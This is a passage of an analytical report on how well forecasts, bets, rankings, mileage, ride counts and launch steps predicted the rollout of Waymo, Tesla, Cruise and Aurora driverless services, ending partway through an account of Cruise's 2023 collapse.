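Benchmarks may work better inside a company. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo's researchers, who found that as they added data and computing power to one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A company that keeps to one design could therefore forecast its own progress with open-loop tests, which are easy to run, but outsiders comparing companies with different designs could not.

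Estimating a lead time would require knowing when each company began using a published idea in its cars, for enough ideas and companies to see a pattern. Companies seldom disclose this, and the few known cases aren't enough for an estimate.

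## Expert forecasts, bets and readiness rankings

Forecasters give a launch date or a probability that anyone can check later, whereas readers of a benchmark score or a patent count have to work out for themselves what it implies about a launch date. Enough of the dates forecast for driverless cars have now passed to score several forecasters.

### Surveys of specialists

In July 2014, the engineering society IEEE published a survey of more than 200 researchers, practitioners, students and officials who worked on autonomous vehicles. Most expected mass-produced cars to have no steering wheel or pedals by 2035. At a symposium near San Francisco that month, the organisers asked about 500 experts when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, and about one in ten said never. Some parents trusted driverless cars with their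 children before then, as Waymo began letting teenagers ride alone in the Phoenix area in 2025.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would drive trucks better than people by 2027.

We can't score these surveys against Waymo's opening in 2020 because none of them asked when a public service would start. A 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey came closer. Its 86 respondents, all decision-makers in the car, transport and software industries, expected robotaxis at large scale by 2030. Their dates were two or three years later than those in McKinsey's 2021 survey. Expert confidence, like investment, fell while the services were spreading. Waymo started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023.

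### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He mainly argued that seven years is a long time and that people were too confident in extrapolating from what the cars could not yet do.

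Almost everyone Christiano asked thought that even 50% was too high. The three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He lowered his estimate to between 50 and 60% in mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018.

He lost the bet in July 2023. By his count, only Phoenix might have met the bet's criteria, and San Francisco was close. A more generous count came to about eight cities, including those where Cruise had a waiting list and those it had only announced. Cruise lost its California permits three months later.

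The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and 50% always scores 0.25. Christiano's 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36. He later thought he should have said 30 to 40%, which would have scored 0.09 to 0.16. A sceptic who said 10% would have scored 0.01.

Christiano nevertheless thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One event can't settle whether he was right, and his dozen bets don't add much evidence because nearly all of them depended on the same outcome. But ten cities had a service less than three years after his deadline, so his view was not absurd.

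### When the tenth city opened

After losing his bet, Christiano made a new forecast. His median was about 2.5 years, or about January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. For a stricter version, in which the service had to cover more than half of a city's commutes, his median was 3.5 years. He had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers this showed how unstable they were.

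Waymo served five of the fifty largest cities by the end of 2025. It opened in Miami in January 2026 to people on a waiting list (CBS News, *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida*, 2026). It also announced its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). In April it began inviting riders in Nashville (Waymo, 2026) and opened Miami to everyone (Waymo, *Florida’s New Way to Ride*, 2026). It opened other cities to everyone later in the year. The table leaves out Orlando, which is too small to be among the fifty.

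| City | First public riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | By end of 2025 | By end of 2025 |
| Miami | 22 January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| San Diego | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

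If services limited to invited riders count, Nashville became the tenth city in April 2026, about three months after Christiano's median. If anyone must be able to hail a car, the tenth city came on 14 October, about nine months after the median. Counting Zoox's service in Las Vegas would move the April date to 24 February, though most of the Strip lies outside the city limits.

Counting Austin and Atlanta is also debatable, because people there book through Uber and can't be sure of getting a Waymo, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Without those two, the tenth city received its first riders on 2 September.

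Christiano was close on any of these counts, and much closer than a simple extrapolation would have been. Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023. At that rate of one new city every three years, it would have reached ten cities in the late 2040s. Christiano correctly expected the expansion to speed up.

The original bet did not require large cities. If invited riders count, Waymo met the bet's terms on 24 February 2026, when it opened in its tenth metropolitan area, about two years and seven months after the deadline. In 2026 Christiano judged that deployment had still come faster than most technical people expected in 2016, and at about the 20th percentile of his own expectations.

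### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about technology and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 |
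| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

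Brooks's ten-city prediction did better than Christiano's. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, so Brooks would also have been right if Waymo had reached its tenth city in 2060. Similarly, his prediction that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would not exist before 2021 counts as correct because nobody has built any.

His clearest miss is the 2032 prediction. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He classed the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than simply wrong, because staff outside the car sometimes help it and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

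Critics think Brooks is changing his criteria after the fact. On Hacker News, a commenter on calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused him of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and argued that Waymo's disengagements in California in 2024, about one every 10,000 miles, were rare enough for its cars to count as self-driving. That figure doesn't refute Brooks, because it comes from test cars with safety drivers and does not count remote assistance. Still, the public can hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which is what most people meant when they asked about driverless taxis.

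In mid-2026, Brooks moved toward his critics in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreeing to count services with remote help for his 50-city prediction. He declared the prediction correct 18 months early, and he is probably right. Waymo added nine cities between late January and early September 2026, and at that rate it would have about 33 by the end of 2027, short of 50. Under the same looser definition, though, his 2032 prediction would have failed.

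Brooks's best forecast was about Tesla. In 2019, when Musk was promising a million robotaxis the next year, Brooks correctly predicted in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that there would be none on 31 December 2020. He counted only cars that had no safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and drove on ordinary streets with human traffic.

The same essay gave only part of a forecast by Aurora's Chris Urmson. Brooks cited him as saying that driverless cars would arrive on the roads over 30 to 50 years. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson had also expected small deployments within five years. Waymo opened to the public 17 months later, so Urmson was right about when deployment would start, but he overestimated its scale, having also talked of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years.

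Brooks did worse on Tesla in 2026. On 1 January he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Three weeks later, Tesla began rides without a monitor. Its service is still small, but it meets the definition of a real service that Brooks used in 2019.

Whether a forecast looks right also depends on when it is scored. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, but only Cruise had lost its permits, and Waymo was still operating.

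### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Fortune (2025) reported that in late June 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance of Tesla opening its Austin robotaxi service to the public in July at less than one in three. Tesla was already carrying invited riders, but that did not count as a public launch. Traders were right to think a July launch unlikely, since Brooks wrote at the end of the year that Tesla was still vetting its passengers.

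A similar condition decided Struct's *Will Waymo launch in Dallas by June 30 2026?*, which had 210 traders. Waymo launched there in February, but the terms excluded invite-only service, and it did not open to everyone until August, five weeks after the deadline. Anyone who foresaw the February launch therefore still had the wrong answer. Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* also required that anyone could register, though it allowed for a shortage of cars. Brooks counted Waymo in three American cities at the start of 2025, so the answer depended mostly on which Chinese services qualified.

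Other questions are still open. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* gave Tesla a 15% chance. Waymo's fleet is far larger, so Tesla will probably lose, although the question also counts driverless trips in customers' own cars. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) asked about a bet on the progress of Waymo and Tesla. Forecasters gave Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, about a 66% chance, but there were only eight of them, too few to learn much from.

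In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Jeff Atwood (codinghorror) announced a $10,000 charity bet with the programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Level 5 cars must have no limit on where they can drive. Waymo's cars work only within an operating area, so Carmack could lose even if robotaxis are in a hundred cities by then.

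Most of the markets here covered events in the coming months, when companies had already announced their plans. They are therefore weak evidence of whether traders could have predicted Waymo's opening years ahead.

### Ranking countries

The consultancy KPMG published its Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The index scored countries on policy and legislation, technology and innovation, infrastructure, and consumer acceptance. It covered 20 countries in the first edition and 30 in the last.

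| Country | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Driverless public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 2 | None by the end of 2022 |
| Singapore | 2 | 2 | 1 | None by the end of 2022 |
| United States | 3 | 4 | 4 | Since 2020 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 9 | 8 | Permission for paid rides in Abu Dhabi in 2025 |
| China | 16 | 20 | 20 | Since 2022 |

The index correctly ranked the United States high but ranked China far too low. In the 2020 edition, the first two countries with services had an average rank of 12, hardly better than the 15.5 expected from picking two of the 30 countries at random.

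The likely reason is that KPMG measured national conditions, including road quality and electric charger density. To open, a robotaxi company needs only one suitable city, permission to operate there and a system that works.

### Ranking companies

Navigant Research, later part of the consultancy Guidehouse, ranked self-driving companies in a series of leaderboards. It scored them on ten criteria, including technology, partners, production strategy, distribution and staying power.

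| Published | Top four, in order | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ford, GM, Renault-Nissan, Daimler | 7th | 12th |
| 2018 | GM, Waymo, Daimler with Bosch, Ford | 2nd | 19th |
| 2020 | Waymo, Ford, Cruise, Baidu | 1st | 18th |
| 2021 | Waymo, Nvidia, Argo AI, Baidu | 1st | 15th |
| 2023 | Mobileye, Waymo, Baidu, Cruise | 2nd | 16th |

Ford ranked first in 2017, but of the top four companies, only GM went on to run a driverless public service, through Cruise. Criteria such as production and distribution favoured carmakers, which knew how to build and sell cars but did not have the software.

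The 2020 edition predicted deployment much better. It came out in March, seven months before Waymo opened to the public, and three of its top four companies deployed. But all four leaders in that year's disengagement ranking also deployed, as did the four companies with the most test miles. The analysts' extra criteria therefore brought no visible improvement, except that they picked out Baidu, which the Californian figures missed.

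The later editions count for less as predictions because Waymo was already carrying passengers. They also contained new mistakes, ranking Argo AI third in 2021, the year before it closed, and Cruise fourth in 2023, the year it lost its permits. Tesla came last in four of the five editions but has since deployed, while most of the companies ranked above it have not.

### What the better forecasters used

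None of these forecasters appears to have calculated a date from disengagement rates, permits or funding. In 2016 Christiano relied on a general rule about how much can change in seven years. Brooks drew on four decades of watching AI and robotics, and argued that people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed of large deployments. He was forecasting from an informal base rate, meaning how similar things have usually gone. This worked well for his forecast about ten cities but badly for San Francisco, where one company moved faster than he expected.

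The most accurate long-range forecast was Christiano's second one. The main change since his first was that self-driving services now existed, so he could count the cities that had them and read about the next ones. He said he knew nothing beyond the public announcements. Brooks used the same information for his 50-city forecast. Brooks also proposed a better measure, the rate at which humans intervene, because it determines whether a service can make money. But companies don't publish that rate, so he couldn't use it to set a date.

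The three insiders Christiano consulted privately were right about 2023, although insiders were often wrong when they announced dates for their own companies. They had less reason to exaggerate in private. This is a tiny sample, but an outsider could have learned more from asking them than from reading a press release.

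## Driverless miles, paid rides and fleet size

Christiano's second forecast was better partly because he could count cities with driverless services. But a count of cities gives one with a few dozen robotaxis the same weight as one with a thousand. Companies and regulators also publish how far cars drive with nobody at the wheel, how many rides they give and how many cars are in the fleets. These figures are closer to deployment than permits or patents are, perhaps so close that they record it rather than predict it.

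### Waymo's miles

Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles in early 2023. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, gives the total for May 2023. Later totals come from The Verge Today, EVMagz, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and the safety page that Waymo updates each quarter.

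| Total through | Driverless miles | Average per week since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | – |
| May 2023 | 2 million | about 60,000 |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | about 350,000 |
| June 2025 | 96 million | 1.4 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 2.4 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.9 million |

Waymo defines its "rider-only" miles as miles driven without a human driver. The name is misleading because the total includes miles that empty cars drive to pick up riders.

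The total of 271.3 million miles also seems to leave out some cities. It is exactly the sum for five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). By then, Waymo was also carrying riders in Miami, Nashville, Orlando and three more Texas cities. The omission may explain why Waymo said in an earlier update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, although its published totals for the second quarter of 2026 work out at 3.9 million a week.

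### Did driverless miles come first?

Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in the year it opened to the public, and it took more than two years after opening to reach a million. High driverless mileage therefore came too late to predict the first deployment.

Miles with a safety driver came much earlier. Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million autonomous miles had taken ten years and the next 10 million only one (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Nearly all of those miles must have had a safety driver. The speedup came shortly before deployment, but the total didn't show how many more miles Waymo would need.

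Before the launch, the indicator that mattered was whether Waymo was driving any driverless miles. It had been doing so since the summer of 2019, but the early riders had signed nondisclosure agreements. Waymo did not publish its driverless miles by city until September 2024.

Those city figures were an early sign of one launch. They included 14,000 driverless miles in Austin through June 2024, so an outsider who noticed the Austin row had about six months' warning before Waymo opened to the public there in March 2025. They gave no such warning for Atlanta, which opened in June 2025 but was missing from that month's figures. Waymo now seems to leave out newer cities altogether, so the page is no longer useful for predicting launches.

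Driverless mileage also did not predict which services would last. By December 2023, Waymo had reported 7.1 million driverless miles in total. Cruise, the only other American company with millions of driverless miles, had already lost its permits.

After a launch, driverless miles rise mostly because the service gives more rides. At that stage they are a coincident indicator, like paid rides, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from them.

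### Projecting Waymo's rides

Waymo mostly announces its ride figures when it passes a round number. It was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 (Young and colleagues). It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (The Star, *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US*, 2024) and 100,000 on 20 August (Mathews, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*, 2024). By 29 October it had reached 150,000.

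Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2024 had used the three figures from that year to project 2026. If rides grow exponentially, they double in some fixed time *d*, and the number of weekly rides *t* days after 11 May 2024 is:

rides = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this curve into a straight line, so ordinary least squares can find the best N₀ and *d*. With *t* = 0, 101 and 171 days, the fit gives N₀ = 50,600 and a doubling time of 107 days. If Waymo's weekly rides instead grow by a constant amount, the best straight line through the same three figures starts at about 47,600 weekly rides and rises by about 4,050 each week.

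The table compares both projections with the figures Waymo later gave. The 2025 figures come from Young and colleagues, and the two for early 2026 come from Waymo (2026) and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The last figure comes from a Waymo spokesperson quoted by FutureSearch, a website that publishes AI-written forecasts.

| Date | Doubling every 107 days | Straight line | Waymo's figure |
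|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | 330,000 | 220,000 | 200,000 |
| 25 April 2025 | 480,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | 3.0 million | 410,000 | over 400,000 |
| Late March 2026 | 4.2 million | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| 17 November 2026 | 19 million | 580,000 | over half a million |

The exponential projection was nearly twice the true figure within six months and about eight times it by March 2026. Including the May 2023 figure lengthens the doubling time to 139 days, but the projection for March 2026 is still 1.8 million.

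The straight line was remarkably accurate, but this was partly luck, because a forecaster in 2024 would have had no good reason to choose it. The exponential curve fitted the three figures better, since the first increase of 50,000 weekly rides took 101 days and the second took only 70. The straight line also implies about −160,000 rides a week in May 2023, which is impossible.

Waymo's growth in 2024 probably included a one-off gain from opening to everyone in San Francisco that June. After that, further growth required more cars, chargers and cleaners. Waymo took 101 days to go from 50,000 to 100,000 rides a week, 191 days to go from 100,000 to 200,000, and eleven months to go from 250,000 to 500,000.

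The number of cities served more than tripled between May 2025 and September 2026, but Waymo's weekly rides probably grew less than threefold, because services in new cities were small at first.

Waymo's annual totals agree with the weekly figures. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than a million rides a month from that spring, and the company later reported 15 million for the whole year, an average of about 290,000 a week. Young and colleagues estimate that Uber and Lyft provide about 20 million rides a day in the United States, around 280 times Waymo's rate of half a million a week.

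### Miles without riders

The CPUC makes companies report their driverless rides and miles in California, so outsiders can see what happened between Waymo's announcements. Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 18% more than in the second quarter, but gave 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer.

Waymo's cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Empty miles therefore rose from about 11.6 million to about 16.0 million, which accounted for about 85% of the increase in total miles. Rides also got longer, from an average of 3.93 miles to 4.25. If they hadn't, miles with passengers would have fallen.

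Hubbard suggests several reasons for the empty miles, though the data can't confirm any of them. Waymo's fleet kept growing through a weak July and August. The company may have been placing cars in areas it was about to open. Its cars may also have been badly spread out after it paused freeway driving in the spring and gradually brought it back. The empty miles could therefore be a sign of expansion into new areas or of too many cars for weak demand, and the total isn't enough to tell which.

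Empty driving is also unavoidable in a taxi service. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to about 58% as Waymo's Californian service matured, then lost about half of that gain in the third quarter.

Estimating rides from miles can produce large errors. In California, Waymo drove about 6.7 miles per ride in the second quarter and 8.2 in the third. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's national mileage had reached 6 million a week by 24 November, which would mean about 900,000 rides a week at 6.7 miles per ride, or 730,000 at 8.2. FutureSearch's own estimate was between 550,000 and 700,000.

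Young and colleagues made a similar mistake. They divided a million miles a week by 200,000 rides to get an average trip of 5 miles. But the million miles presumably included miles driven without passengers, so the average trip would have been shorter.

Alphabet gave no weekly ride figure on its July or October 2026 earnings calls, and in mid-November Waymo was still using the figure of 500,000 a week that it had announced in March. The figures Waymo must report in California show that weekly rides in the state reached 330,400 in April, fell to about 288,000 over July and August, and jumped to 357,000 in September. The September figure is 71% of 500,000, but California had only a little over half of Waymo's cars, so the national total was probably well above 500,000.

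The area covered in Waymo's California filing grew even faster than its miles. The filing listed 6,298 census tracts, the small districts used for Census Bureau statistics, up from 1,796 the quarter before. This matched the larger area that the CPUC had just approved. The filing redacts the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new tracts had any.

### Tesla's supervised and driverless miles

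Tesla has published several mileage figures that count different things. The November 2025 figure comes from DSHR's Blog (2026), and the paid total for July 2026 comes from Electrek. The two figures for miles without a monitor come from Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and the last figure comes from Kothari.

| Date | Total miles | What Tesla counted |
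|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | about 700,000 | Paid miles, all with staff on board |
| 22 July 2026 | about 2.5 million | Paid miles, with or without staff |
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 | Miles without a monitor |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million | Miles without a monitor |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, undefined |

Tesla's customers have also driven billions of miles with the company's Level 2 software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while watching the road. Tesla's supporters argued that this experience would bring the software to a tipping point, after which Tesla's driverless miles would quickly overtake Waymo's. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) gave some credence to this argument but pointed out the huge difference between a driverless car and one whose human driver is liable for what happens.

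In December 2025, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said Tesla had nowhere near Waymo's 100 million rider-only miles, according to EVMagz. Elon Musk replied that Waymo "never really had a chance against Tesla". Dean was right about the mileage, since Tesla did not yet have a commercial robotaxi without a supervisor. But Tesla had one about six weeks later, which Waymo's lead in miles did not predict.

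Supervised miles predicted Tesla's deployment poorly. They grew for years while Musk missed his dates, so they could not have been used to predict when Tesla would launch. They also did not indicate which companies would deploy, as GM's high Super Cruise mileage showed.

Paid miles were no better as a leading indicator. Tesla added about 900,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so its service appeared to have stalled. But in the six weeks after 22 July, it drove 620,000 miles without monitors, more than all its previous unmonitored miles combined. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), a major reason was that Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

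Some of the increase therefore came from an existing service moving from supervised to driverless operation. That is still real deployment, but a total that mixed supervised and driverless miles would have hidden it. DesignRush's *Waymo Widens Robotaxi Lead Against Tesla With 450K Weekly Paid Rides* made this kind of mistake by crediting Tesla with a million autonomous miles in the Bay Area, where an employee sits in the driver's seat.

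Tesla's December claim of 10 million miles has the same problem. Kothari noted that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised rides or road testing before the paid service began. If all the miles were driverless, Tesla must have averaged about 700,000 a week from 3 September. Its best week by mid-October was 558,000 miles, so the total could be all driverless if its mileage kept growing by about a fifth every week until December. If the total includes supervised miles, Tesla could have reached it with much slower growth.

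Comparisons between companies can also use figures from different periods. In October 2026, after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin, Musk said the contest with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explains that the chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects the companies' own reports. The chart compared Tesla's 438,000 driverless miles in the week to 18 October with Waymo's average of 406,000 a week from April to June.

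The dates differ because Tesla reports weekly and Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo's national mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, so its Austin mileage in October may well have been higher than Tesla's. Waymo's national average of 3.9 million miles a week in the spring was about seven times Tesla's best week. But Tesla's Austin mileage had grown 30% in one week, and even at half that rate it would soon pass Waymo's national spring average.

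A comparison of two American companies also leaves out the Chinese ones. An index by the research firm Autnmy AI ranked Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide second, third and fourth in June 2026, behind Waymo and ahead of Tesla, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). They ranked so high because of their growth outside the United States, which American mileage reports and Californian ride data don't cover.

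### How many cars

Sources count different cars when they report fleet size. The Waymo figures come from Axios, recall notices and Bloomberg's city figures. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) report the recall notices, and *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's figures. The first Tesla figure is from *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026), the second is from ABC News, and the last is Robotaxi Tracker's count, as Kothari reports it.

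| Date | Company | Vehicles | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,500 | Fleet |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Vehicles under recall |
| September 2026 | Waymo | at least 3,800 | Fleets in cities with a service |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Vehicles under recall |
| June 2026 | Tesla | about 34 | Robotaxis |
| September 2026 | Tesla | about 200 | Cars without safety drivers |
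| December 2026 | Tesla | over 1,300 | Robotaxis, by crowd-sourced count |

Axios and Miller published their Waymo figures one day apart, but the recall covered about 370 more vehicles. A recall applies to every car with the fault, presumably including those in workshops, in storage or in cities that haven't opened yet. The number of cars a company owns or registers is therefore an upper limit on the number that can pick up passengers. The gap between the two could be a leading indicator, because a company needs cars before it can put them into service, but idle cars create the same gap.

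The Tesla counts are harder to reconcile. Hale's 34 is probably too low, since the same article lists only about 3,000 Waymo cars in the month Axios reported 3,500. Tesla's fleet may have grown from 200 to 1,300 in three months, but a crowd-sourced count can also include cars that people saw once and no longer carry passengers.

Mileage gives a rough check on fleet size. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,000 miles a week each in the second quarter of 2026. If Tesla's cars drove as much, Tesla would have needed about 560 of them to cover the 558,000 miles of its best week up to mid-October. By December, Tesla therefore either had more than doubled its working fleet again or had many cars that drove much less than Waymo's.

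Estimating rides from fleet size can be as inaccurate as estimating them from miles. Herger started from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo had about a third of its cars, and estimated about 4 million rides a month nationally. That would be over 900,000 a week, nearly twice Waymo's published figure.

The 1.4 million is almost certainly the total for all of California, where Waymo averaged 1.36 million rides a month that quarter. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles together. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, the same method gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or a little under 600,000 a week, which is close to the straight-line projection from 2024.

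## Launch steps, remote help and safety events

Unlike Waymo's ride totals, the steps before an opening help predict when a particular city will open, because Waymo takes them in much the same order everywhere. It announces the city, tests there with safety drivers, removes the drivers while only employees ride, and then invites the public.

### From announcement to first riders

The table gives the month Waymo took each of these steps in ten cities. First public riders include people Waymo invited from a list. The last two columns count the months to the first public riders, one from the announcement and the other from the first driverless employee rides. A dash marks a city left out of that comparison.

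| City | Announced | Driverless, employees only | First public riders | From announcement | From employee rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | February 2023 | March 2024 | 17 | 13 |
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | 19 | 12 |
| Atlanta | September 2024 | – | June 2025 | 9 | – |
| Miami | December 2024 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 13 | 2 |
| Dallas | July 2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
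| Nashville | September 2025 | – | April 2026 | 7 | – |
| Denver | September 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | 12 | under 2 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | 10 | under 2 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | 10 | under 2 |
| Las Vegas | November 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | 10 | 2 |

The table has no column for testing with safety drivers because testing can start before or after a city's announcement. Waymo announced Denver on 2 September 2025 and planned to send cars that autumn, but it had tested cars in Las Vegas and San Diego months before it promised a service in either city.

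The median wait from announcement to first public riders was 10 months. Waymo took about eight months to get from the announcement to driverless employee rides, and then about two months to admit the public. Only the employee-only period became shorter, falling from about a year in Los Angeles and Austin to at most three months in later cities. The time from announcement to removing the driver was four months in Los Angeles, seven in Austin, and four to eleven in later cities.

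Removing the driver is therefore a dependable signal with a short lead time. On 8 July 2026, Waymo wrote that it would soon start driverless rides for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. All four had public riders within ten weeks. A forecaster using Miami and Dallas as a guide would have expected roughly this timing, even though, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), the new cities were also getting a newer vehicle and newer software.

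The time from the first invited riders to a service open to everyone varies much more. It was six weeks in San Diego and Tampa and nearly eight months in San Antonio. News reports can confuse the two stages. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could hail a ride, but Waymo was admitting people gradually from lists of tens of thousands.

### Cities that did not open

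The medians above include only cities that opened, so they make an announcement look more reliable than it is. Waymo lists 30 American cities where it drives or plans to drive, and half of them had no public riders by early December 2026.

Some of those plans are recent, but others are late. Waymo said in March 2025 that it would open in Washington, D.C. in 2026, and it gave the same year for Detroit, Minneapolis and New Orleans. As of December 2026, none of the four had opened. In New York City, Waymo had only tested with safety drivers when its permits expired in March 2026. A month earlier, the state's governor had dropped a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state because it lacked support in the legislature.

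Politics seems to explain more of these delays than technology. The Minneapolis city council voted in October 2026 to require human drivers in robotaxis, and the mayor vetoed the resolution. Most of the cities that opened quickly are in Texas and Florida, where state law is permissive. A Waymo announcement there is a better sign of a launch than one in the Northeast, although the wording is much the same.

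### Aurora's readiness measure

Aurora gave investors a number for how ready its self-driving trucks were, which outsiders usually have to infer. Its Autonomy Readiness Measure estimated the share of safety case work completed for its first route, the freeway between Dallas and Houston. A score of 100% would mean Aurora had the evidence it required of itself to remove the driver.

The score was above 90% by the middle of 2024, when Aurora was promising a launch by the end of that year. Aurora had already missed an earlier target of late 2023. In October 2024 it postponed again, to April 2025, and its first driverless commercial deliveries began at the end of that month.

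Aurora's measure rose before the launch but was a poor guide to the date. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a truck launch in 2024, but the last few per cent took most of a year, presumably because Aurora had left the hardest evidence until the end. Aurora also decided what belonged in the safety case and how much each part counted, so it could have raised the score by redefining the work. There is no sign that it did, but no outsider could have checked.

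Completing the safety case also didn't guarantee that the truck would run with no one in the driver's seat. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in that seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its system did not need an observer. No other company published a comparable percentage, so we can't tell whether it would distinguish firms that launch from firms that don't.

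### The collapse of Cruise

In the summer of 2023, Cruise did well on almost every measure available to outsiders. It had permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Its cars had driven a million driverless miles by February and about five million by the autumn, roughly level with Waymo. In September it published a comparison in which its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had about two-thirds fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers.

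In June, San Francisco's fire chief said robotaxis were "not ready for prime time". Her department had written at least 39 reports that year of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis getting in firefighters' way. On 17 August, a week after the CPUC's approval, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

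On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She stayed pinned under it until emergency crews arrived, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

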